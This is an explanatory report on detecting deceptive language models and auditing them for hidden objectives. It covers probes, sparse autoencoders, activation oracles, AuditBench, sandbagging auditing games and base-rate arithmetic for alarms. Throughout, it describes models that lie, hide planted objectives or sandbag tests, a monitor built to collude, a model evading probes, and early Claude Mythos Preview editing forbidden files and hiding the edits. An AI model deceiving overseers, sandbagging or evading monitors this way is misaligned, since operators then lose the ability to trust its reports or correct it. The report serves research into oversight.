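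The chain-of-thought judge did best by a wide margin, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the chain of thought to verify the hidden beliefs, removing training examples whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. A model that lied without writing about it would have been harder for the judge to catch, and the newest commercial models write down less of their reasoning.

Any such test is somewhat circular. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, a researcher has to detect the belief, so the test models can only contain lies that at least one method can already find. If anything, this makes detectors look better than they are. The researchers also did not train any model to evade the detectors, and all 13 models came from two closely related Qwen models. Results could differ for another model family or another way of learning to lie.

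Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as that it is at least 95% likely not to hold a particular goal. They think it more plausible that detectors can contribute moderate evidence to a wider audit. Both judgments seem fair given the result of 0.65.

Asking a model directly works no better, at least with some models. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B whether it had a hidden objective, it gave four false confessions in reply to 22 questions, although nobody had planted one.

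### Deception that nobody asked for

A deployed agent is more likely to deceive because its situation rewards deception than because someone told it to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two cases in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed scenarios, the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous scenarios, the prompt contained only an incentive to deceive, and a second model judged whether the reply was deceptive.

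Probes trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on spontaneous deception. The probes trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that has learned to find them can also easily detect the more obvious traces of instructed deception. A developer who can collect only one set of training examples should probably collect examples of spontaneous deception.

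The gap was much larger when the probe had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructions correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Even the probe trained on spontaneous examples correctly labelled only 77% of the omissions. In the grid case, leaving a broken unit out of the report would be an omission.

Luikham found almost no readable sign of spontaneous deception (an AUROC of 0.604) at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. The sign appeared as the model wrote. Operators could still use a probe to hold back a finished report, but it couldn't warn the control room that the agent was about to mislead it.

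Luikham also tested whether the directions affect behaviour by adding them to or subtracting them from the model's activations as it wrote. When the model had made something up, subtracting the direction derived from instructed fabrication produced an honest reply in 97% of cases, compared with 35% for random directions. This is evidence that the two kinds of deception share some internal mechanisms, although the number of cases was small. The study covers one model, with scenarios written by another model, and the judge agreed with a human on only 82 to 85% of a sample of 120 replies.

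Results for a smaller model were less encouraging. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play in Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to the insider trader. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.706 on the trader's report and 0.874 on a second set, in which the trader has to confirm its account. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, it reached 0.606.

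A probe trained on the trader's own reports reached 0.936, so the information was present in the activations, but the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction. This mistake is easy to make because activations seem to contain many directions that separate honest from deceptive answers. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe, deleted the direction it used and trained another, and could repeat this almost 100 times in some models before the signal was gone. Some of those directions may reflect deception in general and others details of the training examples, and nothing in the fitting algorithm favors the first kind.

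Yoo and Skapars tried to choose better directions. They split the role-play activations into their 100 largest patterns of variation, had a language model describe each pattern from examples, and kept the 19 that it judged most likely to apply elsewhere. A probe restricted to those 19 reached 0.881 on the trader's reports, up from 0.706. On sandbagging it reached only 0.662. The method doesn't need examples of the new kind of deception, which operators lack, but so far it has succeeded only once, on one small model.

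### What it means for a model to believe otherwise

All of these studies rely on labels for what a model believes, and those labels can be correct only if there is a fact about what the model believes. If an engineer says that the grid agent believes the figure is 700, something inside the network should make that true.

A reasonable minimum for calling the report a lie is that some internal state tracks the fact, meaning that the state would have been different if the plant data had pointed to 1,200. The agent should also use that state, for example by advising a colleague to keep a gas plant on standby, or by giving the lower figure, 700, when nothing depends on the answer. The state also has to be active while the agent writes the report. An agent that could work out 700 in another conversation, but doesn't do so in this one, is mistaken and not lying. The models with the gender secret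 come close to this standard, because they use the belief in a translation and reason about it while denying it.

"It believes otherwise" has a definite meaning to the extent that these signs agree, and in a language model they may not. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Anthropic found separate, unconnected mechanisms in Claude for knowing that bananas are yellow and for confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If the grid agent works similarly, one part of the network could represent the figure as 700 while another part classifies the sentence that gives 1,200 as true. An engineer could then say with equal justification that the agent believes 700 or that it believes 1,200.

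A belief may also have no single location in the network. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that nobody yet knows how to translate descriptions of a network's beliefs and intentions into descriptions of the algorithm it runs. If one internal variable corresponds to one belief, a probe can read it. But the network might store the same fact in several overlapping ways, or the belief might exist only as a pattern in how the whole system behaves. The essay borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor who sees the colleges, libraries and offices of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

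Role-playing also complicates lie detection. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines whether a model that plays Aristotle and denies that the Earth orbits the Sun changes only its output or also what it internally represents as true. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) studies this question with truth probes, which researchers train on true and false statements instead of honest and deceptive answers.

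Ghosh asked four families of open-weight models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then accepted 41 to 89% of the false claims that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6% without the role, and the truth probes' readings for those claims also moved towards "true". A lie detector built on such a probe would classify the model's answers as sincere. The model is lying if it still holds the beliefs it has without the role, but not if it has taken on the scholar's beliefs, and the probe doesn't show which is the case.

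Ghosh also removed the truth directions from the activations to see whether the answers depended on them. This reduced the effect of the role by at most 13%. A second probe, placed where the model produces its answer, correlated strongly with the answers but accounted for at most 18% of the effect. The probes therefore detected something that accompanies the answer but does little to produce it. By the standard above, this is weak evidence of belief, because the model hardly uses the state the probes detected. Ghosh is fairly confident of the main effect but less confident of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

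Commercial agents usually have a role, even if it is only a vendor's description of a cheerful assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait differently under different personas, so a probe trained on the default assistant may become less accurate the more an agent's role differs from that default.

Even if the grid agent does have one definite estimate of spare capacity, that estimate can be hard to extract. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a faulty sensor shows a 500-megawatt unit running, but the agent has inferred from the grid's frequency that the unit is down. Engineers train a program to read the agent's activations and answer the question "is the unit running?", using their own checks to supply the correct answers. The program could learn to read the agent's estimate, or it could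 learn to predict what an engineer would conclude from the control-room data.

Both strategies give the same answer whenever the engineers are right, so the training examples can't distinguish them, and adding more examples that the engineers have checked correctly doesn't help. The strategies give different answers when the control-room data mislead the engineers, which is when the company needs the program most. The dispatcher's logs had the same problem, since they were consistent with pursuing either reliability or revenue until there was a shortage. Kumar's probe is a simple real case, because in its training data the instruction to lie and the lie itself always appeared under the same label.

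One response is to use very simple probes, in the hope that reading an estimate is simpler than imitating an engineer. Like the tie-breakers for choosing among objectives, this is an assumption about the network and may be wrong. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein were already pessimistic in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, which raises conceptual objections to probing for beliefs and shows some failures in LLaMA 30B.

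It is also formally impossible for a probe to be right about every sentence, though this has little practical importance here. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) applies the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. If a sentence says, in effect, "the probe scores this sentence as false", the probe is wrong whatever score it gives. The theorem doesn't prevent a probe from being right about a statement about spare capacity, because that statement doesn't refer to the probe.

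### The case for using probes anyway

The best argument for probes is that they need very little computation. Gemma 3 27B performs roughly 27 billion multiplications for each token it writes, and a probe on one of its layers adds 5,376, or about one for every five million the model already performs. An operator with access to the activations can therefore score every output. Having a second language model read every output takes far more computation, so a company might use the probe to select the most suspicious ones and send only those to the second model or to a person.

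*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI, 2026) argues that a probe can't collude with the model it monitors because it has no aims of its own. To show that a language-model monitor can collude, FAR.AI built one that judged transcripts accurately, except that it always passed transcripts it had produced itself when they contained help with biological weapons. FAR.AI also built a model that persuaded a weak monitor to accept a program written only to pass the one test it would face, even though FAR.AI had warned the monitor about that trick. A probe doesn't read arguments, so it can't be persuaded by them. This is an advantage, given how often AISI's monitor missed violations once it could read the agent's reasoning.

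FAR.AI also argues that strategic deception needs a consistent internal record of the truth, because the model has to avoid contradicting itself across many situations. This is plausible for a long deception but less so for the grid agent, which only has to write one wrong number. FAR.AI accepts that simple probes lose information and can pick out the wrong feature, and it calls for much larger and more varied tests. Richer tools, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, are meant to extract more information from the same activations.

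Some developers want to use probes in training as well as in monitoring. If a probe could detect when a model was making something up, its score could serve as a penalty that would train the model to do so less. But this training can make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to change the activations that the probe reads while behaving as before.

When Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, trained a model to hallucinate less, it tried to prevent the model from learning to evade the probe that detects hallucinations. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Because the copy's weights didn't change, the model in training presumably couldn't lower its score just by rearranging its own activations and had to change what it wrote. Goodfire also wants to make training a closed loop, in which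 developers measure what a model is learning and correct it as they go.

FAR.AI rewarded models for answers that a program could check and reports that they showed surprisingly little tendency to evade probes. It suggests that a model relies on its internal representations for its other abilities and can't easily rebuild them late in training. Neither this result nor Goodfire's concerns a model with a strong incentive to deceive.

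Only the developer can probe a rented model. A grid company with an open-weight model can run its own probe, but it will need a new one for each model, since activations have different meanings in different networks. It should also test the probe again after every update. The company would need its own examples too. It could replay archived days with a prompt that rewards low reserve purchases but contains no instruction to lie, then compare the agent's reports with the known capacity. Some wrong reports would be plain errors, so staff would have to check whether the agent had the right figure before they labelled a report deceptive.

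## Auditing a model for hidden objectives with interpretability tools

A probe scores a statement, so its builder must already know what kind of fault to look for. An alignment audit is a structured search for a hidden objective or behaviour when nobody knows whether the model has one. Suppose the grid agent has learned to keep reserve purchases low. A lie detector might flag Tuesday's figure of 1,200 megawatts. An auditor would try to find the pattern behind it, which is that the agent overstates spare capacity whenever reserve is expensive. Knowing this pattern would explain Tuesday's report and help the auditor predict what the agent will report next winter.

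Auditing a model for hidden objectives is harder than detecting a lie because the auditor has to think of the right hypothesis before testing it. Auditors can get ideas by talking to the model, but a model with a hidden objective won't disclose it when asked. So they also use interpretability tools, which read or change the model's internal computation, and ways of prompting that an ordinary user wouldn't try.

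### Tools that read or change activations

Most individual numbers in a model's activations don't correspond to a single concept. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that the company's researchers found some neurons with a clear meaning, but the vast majority mixed many unrelated words and concepts. This mixing, called superposition, lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons.

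A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a second, much simpler network that engineers train on activations from one layer of the model. It takes in a list of activations *x*, converts it into a much longer list *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), *x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *x̂* is the rebuilt version of *x*. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to minimise the loss

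*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises every non-zero entry in *f* in proportion to its size, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few entries at a time. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the autoencoder can mix concepts just as the model does, and if λ is very large, it sets every entry to zero and reconstructs almost nothing.

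For example, let *x* be (3, 4), and suppose the autoencoder has three directions of length 1, namely (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can build *x* exactly from three units of the first and four of the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or from five units of the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours using the third direction alone because the penalty is smaller. If that direction is active mainly when the model processes text about, say, saving money, the autoencoder has isolated a concept that the raw activations spread over two numbers.

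Researchers call each entry in *f* a feature. A language model usually labels the feature after reading the passages where it is most active, and the auditor gets a list of labels for each token. The list is probably far from complete. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

The logit lens is simpler and needs no training. A language model's last step is to multiply the final layer's activations by a matrix that converts them into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer and lists the tokens that would have scored highest if the model had stopped there. If the grid agent writes "1,200" but "700" scores highest at an earlier layer, the auditor has a reason to investigate.

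Auditors can also change the model's activations and see how it responds. To make a steering vector, they run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a deceptive answer, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model answers a new question, and compare the steered answer with the normal one. Larger multiples tend to bring out more of the hidden behaviour but also make the text less coherent.

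In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models called activation oracles, which take another model's activations and a question about them as input and answer in plain English. In their example, the model being examined plays a game in which it must lead the user to guess the word "tree" without ever saying it. The oracle identifies both the aim of the game and the secret word from that model's activations.

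An oracle can answer correctly without reading anything hidden. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text alone. For example, if the grid agent's prompt tells it to save money, an oracle that reports this aim tells auditors nothing beyond what is already in the transcript.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a related tool with a built-in check. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, and Anthropic found that the descriptions became more informative as the match improved. A close match shows that the description carries information about the activation, but individual statements in it could still be false.

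Auditors who have a model from both before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) can run the same text through the two versions and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference reflects what the fine-tuning changed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Minder and colleagues let a language-model agent make such comparisons, it inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This method could work well on a product a vendor has built from an open-weight model, since the original is public, but it can't reveal an objective that the original already had.

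### Tools that work through text

Three other tools need no access to activations, but they need more control over the input than a chat window gives. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. For example, an auditor might start the grid agent's answer with "The reason I count the slow plants is".

The other two take the model out of its role as an assistant. A chat model reads a conversation as one text with markers that show who is speaking. If the auditor ends the text with the user's marker, the model writes what it expects a user to say, which can reflect the conversations it was trained on. In text completion, the auditor removes the markers and supplies the start of an ordinary document, perhaps just the word "Dear". A model that has learned to keep a secret when it answers as an assistant may reveal it in these settings.

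### AuditBench

To compare the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, inventing citations about AI safety, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned it from example conversations in which an assistant behaved that way. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had observed the behaviour in the model. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version used only examples of good evasive answers, while the stricter version also penalised confessions.

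The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5 running as an agent, could always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran every combination of tool and suspect model 16 times.

| What the investigator could use | Runs with a correct guess |
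|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, inputs written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and sampling of the user's turn, inputs written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, inputs written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools, without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was a second copy of Haiku that wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and collected the answers. Without it, the three text tools were no better than chat alone. The gains came mostly from the models trained on documents, where text completion with the helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs. Text completion probably worked well on those models because completing a document resembles their training.

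White-box tools helped the investigator with only one group of models, those trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. Its average success rate on them rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models trained on conversations and given the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. After the stricter training, white-box tools lowered the rate slightly, by 3.5 points on the document models and 3.8 points on the conversation models. The strictly trained conversation models were the hardest group, with an average success rate of 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat chat alone on them by more than 2.1 points.

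Even these figures overstate how useful the investigator would be in practice. An operator who receives ten guesses still has to find out which of them, if any, is right. Every model tested also had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### When an interpretability tool made the difference

One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On the model that was trained on documents and given the milder training, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder's feature labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias showed.

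However, text completion and prefilling with the helper each succeeded in 15, so the secret could be found without looking inside the model. This model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to adjust their tools before the main experiment. They did not tune the tools to this behaviour alone, but the result may still somewhat overstate how well the tools work.

No white-box tool helped with a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. One reason may be that the autoencoder, oracle and logit lens read activations from a fixed set of 50 general questions, none of which would have triggered the favouritism. Sampling the user's turn with the helper worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to test how it treated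 people from different companies. A grid agent that reported accurately only to inspectors would present the same difficulty, because its behaviour would also depend on who it was dealing with.

### Why useful evidence went to waste

Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When the investigator could prefill the model's response, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. The helper fixed this by automatically generating many unusual inputs.

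Other tools distracted the investigator. In one setup, it could read summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had already held with the suspect. These summaries helped it find a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it questioned the suspect only about a third as often, and frequently pursued ideas from the summaries that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. It found a model that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

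Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, as the original Llama did when Cooney and colleagues questioned it. The investigator then spent its time on these false leads.

Even relevant evidence didn't always lead the investigator to the right hypothesis. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. An auditor who knew the answer would recognise the connection at once, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Sheshadri and colleagues used it, so the success rates probably understate what current models could do with the same tools.

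### Audits that included innocent models

An auditing game can measure false positives as well as missed detections if some of the models aren't hiding anything. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such a game at AISI with collaborators from FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were or how the first team had trained them. This kind of concealment matters to infrastructure operators because a model that hides its hacking ability could pass a safety test and then receive access to sensitive systems.

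One of the two sandbagging models, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model unless a password appeared in its input. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. The first team also gave two of the innocent models odd habits that might look suspicious. One used too many double negatives, and the other sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third innocent model was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger.

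After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Cedar's mistakes didn't look suspicious in the transcripts because they were the same kinds of mistakes made by a model that really was weaker.

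Probes had pointed to Cedar on many of the tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, so the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the result. Their mistrust was reasonable, since they couldn't tell whether the probes were reacting to deception or to a harmless habit.

In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned a model on one correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score on the test jumped. Cedar's score did, which showed that it had been holding back. But the auditors had become less suspicious of Oak and ran out of time to try the method on hacking exercises, so they ended with two of five correct. Later analysis found that Oak would have gained 35 percentage points on those exercises. The method also raised the score of one model that wasn't holding back by 10 points on a science test, so a jump doesn't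 prove deliberate underperformance.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers could use this training to remove possible sandbagging even when they can't detect it. A grid company has correct capacity figures for past days, so it could have its agent trained on them. However, training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on hacking exercises. Similarly, training on ordinary days might not change an agent's behaviour during shortages.

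The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Both sandbagging models showed suspicious features, including ones for hedging, refusal and programming errors. But on the same tests, the strongest feature in the original Llama model was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although that model had not refused any requests. An auditor who didn't already know the answer might well have concluded that it was sandbagging. The researchers disagreed about how much autoencoders would have helped during the game.

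### Audits before a model's release

Anthropic used interpretability in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It tried activation oracles, features from sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. An attribution graph traces how some features activate others. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which then helps produce the answer "Austin".

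The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes a section on white-box analyses, including large-scale monitoring of activations from reinforcement learning. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used gradients to identify which features mattered for a particular output. Gradients estimate how much the output would change if a feature became slightly stronger or weaker.

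In a few internal tests, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and tried to hide it. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the files' change history. Interpretability tools showed that features linked to concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such behaviour. This activity makes an innocent explanation less likely, but the actions already looked like a cover-up. The tools helped explain behaviour that was visible without them, which is easier than finding an objective that nobody suspects.

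Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.7 later that month. According to All Things How, the model mentioned evaluation in fewer than 1% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models, a result that would have been hard to get from text alone. The suppression itself may explain part of the increase, as with Sonnet 4.5, but the result still makes the rarity of those mentions less reassuring. Anthropic released the model without fully resolving the question.

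### Why planted behaviours differ from natural ones

AuditBench and the auditing games test methods on behaviours that researchers planted, but operators worry about objectives that arose by accident. Planted behaviours may be easier to find because the training that produces them is narrow and repeats one theme thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. An objective that formed gradually during long, varied training could be spread more widely through the network. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that one correct example unlocks a password-protected ability more easily than it would change a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

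In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find. Cedar and Oak learned directly when to do badly, so they never had to reason about it in writing, whereas a model that decided for itself when to underperform might leave traces in its chain of thought. Cedar might also have lacked a clear internal representation of itself as deceptive, which would leave a probe less to detect. The people who built these models were also trying to mislead the auditors, for example by adding double negatives to confuse a probe, which ordinary training doesn't do.

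The difference between test models and commercial models may also affect which tools look best. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* notes that developers put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly and harmless than researchers put into a test model. The commercial model may therefore be much better at saying the right thing, while its activations remain more informative than its text. If so, AuditBench makes text-based tools look stronger than they would be on a real product. The results after stricter training against confession only partly support this, because white-box tools did worse too, though that training was still light compared with what a commercial model goes through.

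### The dispute over interpretability

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote that essay in 2025, prompted by Amodei's. He argues against a view he once held, that only interpretability could reliably expose a deceptive AI because the AI could fake its words but not its internal computation. Nanda agrees that words are unreliable evidence, but he thinks the view's supporters overlook equally serious weaknesses in interpretability.

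He writes that current tools miss some concepts and mislabel others, and that researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing to check an explanation against. Models also seem to contain many messy special-case rules alongside the parts that researchers can interpret neatly. Finding a mechanism for deception would be strong evidence of it, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence against it, because nobody knows how much of the network they need to understand before they can rule deception out. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that researchers can't interpret with these tools.

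Nanda still wants researchers to use interpretability as one layer among several. Even a weak tool is useful if its errors differ from those of the other tools. His team has since moved away from trying to understand whole models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he cites work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. According to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

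Amodei is much more optimistic. He compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which can be informative but is unreliable. He wants something like a brain scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, and he would bet strongly on getting it within five to ten years. Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei adds that companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can set firm limits on its errors, and that better interpretability could change this. He openly says that Anthropic plans to profit from the technology.

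In support, he describes an earlier game in which researchers planted a flaw in a model and several teams found it, some of them with interpretability tools. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the flaw. The game tested a single model with a single flaw, and it came before the much less favourable results from AISI and AuditBench.

Nanda and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Nanda is mainly concerned with systems far more capable than people, and suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect most problems. A tool that found 80% of them would meet that goal but fall far short of Nanda's standard. They do disagree about what to expect from further research and how much a safety case should rely on interpretability.

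AuditBench mostly supports Nanda's view. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, and the best tools worked through text. White-box tools added an average of less than seven points in the most favourable group, which is far from a brain scan, even allowing for the small investigator and the likelihood that Anthropic has better tools in-house. The results don't refute Amodei's longer forecast, whose deadline is still years away.

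The AISI game is harder to fit to either position. Text-based methods led the auditors to clear a sandbagging model that probes had correctly flagged, as Amodei would expect. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits, and training the models worked better than either probes or text-based methods. With Opus 4.7, interpretability did reveal something that reading transcripts had missed, but the method, suppressing one known representation and watching what the model did, is closer to Nanda's practical approach than to a full scan. On present evidence, Nanda's position is the better guide for an operator, who should treat an interpretability result as one piece of evidence rather than as a certificate.

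### What a clean audit is worth

Most audits of commercial models end without a serious finding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". How much such a verdict should reassure an operator depends on how often the audit would miss a hidden objective and how often it would clear an honest model. If *q* is the probability of a hidden objective before the audit, *m* the miss rate and *c* the share of honest models that the audit clears, then the probability after a clean result is

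*qm* / (*qm* + (1 − *q*)*c*).

Suppose an operator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective. AuditBench's failure rates can serve as rough values for *m*, although they count runs that produced no correct guess, not runs that declared the model clean. The best tool failed in 42% of runs, and the average tool failed in 77.8% of runs on the hardest models.

| Miss rate | Suspicion after a clean audit, if it clears every honest model | If it clears half of them |
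|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 42% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| 77.8% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

With the highest miss rate, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has a hidden objective only from 10% to 8%. If the audit also wrongly flags half of all honest models, a clean result raises that probability, because a model with a hidden objective is then more likely to pass than an honest one. Something like this happened in the first phase of the AISI game, where the only model the auditors cleared was a sandbagger. But one game with five models is too small to estimate either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate.

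Repeating the audit helps only if the misses are independent. An investigator that finds a behaviour in 1 run out of 16 would then have about a 92% chance of finding it at least once in 40 runs. But with ten guesses per run, somebody would have to check 400 guesses. More runs won't help if the tools never expose the behaviour, as the white-box tools never exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers.

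Auditors can also share blind spots, as related monitors can. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that many of the model's evaluators came from its own model family. The paper argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

A developer could measure how often its audit misses hidden objectives by planting different objectives in several copies of the model, leaving other copies unchanged, and giving them all to auditors who don't know which are which. In a model meant for a grid company, one planted objective might be to understate how much reserve power the grid needs. If the auditors found nine of ten planted objectives and flagged none of the unchanged copies, a clean result for the real model would be some evidence that it has no hidden objective, though natural objectives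 may not be as easy to find as planted ones. If they found only two of ten, the grid company would have little reason to trust a clean result.

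## From an alarm to a decision: false alarms and independent measurements

An audit happens once, or once per update, whereas a detector in service scores every report. With that many reports, even a good detector raises so many false alarms that staff need another way to check whether a suspect report is true. Grid operators and banks can often do this without access to the model by using meters and ledgers, which record many of the same facts.

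### One deceptive report among 10,000

Suppose a grid company's AI systems write 10,000 reports a day and one of them is deceptive. The company's detector catches 95% of deceptive reports at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is much better than the lie detectors described earlier did on unfamiliar kinds of lies. On an average day it flags 0.95 deceptive reports and about 100 of the 9,999 honest ones. The probability that a flagged report is deceptive is therefore

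0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.94%.

In general, if a share π of reports is deceptive and the detector has catch rate *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

Halving the detector's false-positive rate would nearly double its precision, while catching every deceptive report would raise it only to 0.99%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about software that looks for hackers, arguing that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. For half of the grid company's alarms to be real, its detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest report in 10,500.

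The figure of one deceptive report a day is a guess. With ten a day the precision would be 8.7%, and with one a month it would be about 0.03%. For this reason, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates. It also notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate. If the detector checks only the 100 of the 10,000 reports that determine how much reserve the company buys, and the deceptive report is among them, it raises about one false alarm a day and 49% of its alarms are real. But nobody checks the other 9,900 reports.

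An alarm with a precision of 0.94% can be worth acting on if the response costs little enough. If a response costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* when the report is deceptive, it saves money on average when the probability of deception is above *C*/*L*. Suppose the loss is $100,000. Looking up the plant data again for $50 is worthwhile above 0.05%, so the alarm justifies it. Buying $20,000 of extra reserve is worthwhile only above 20%, so the company should do the lookup first.

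### Adding a second detector

The company could add a second detector with the same error rates and raise an alarm only when both flag a report. If their errors are independent, they both flag the deceptive report on about 90% of days (0.95 × 0.95) and both flag an honest report about once a day (9,999 × 0.01 × 0.01). Precision rises from under 1% to about 47%.

That gain depends on how the second detector scores the 100 honest reports that the first one flagged. If the honest reports used to train both detectors came from ordinary days, both may flag an honest report about a storm.

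| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 | 47% |
| 10% | 10 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 50 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 100 | 0.9% |

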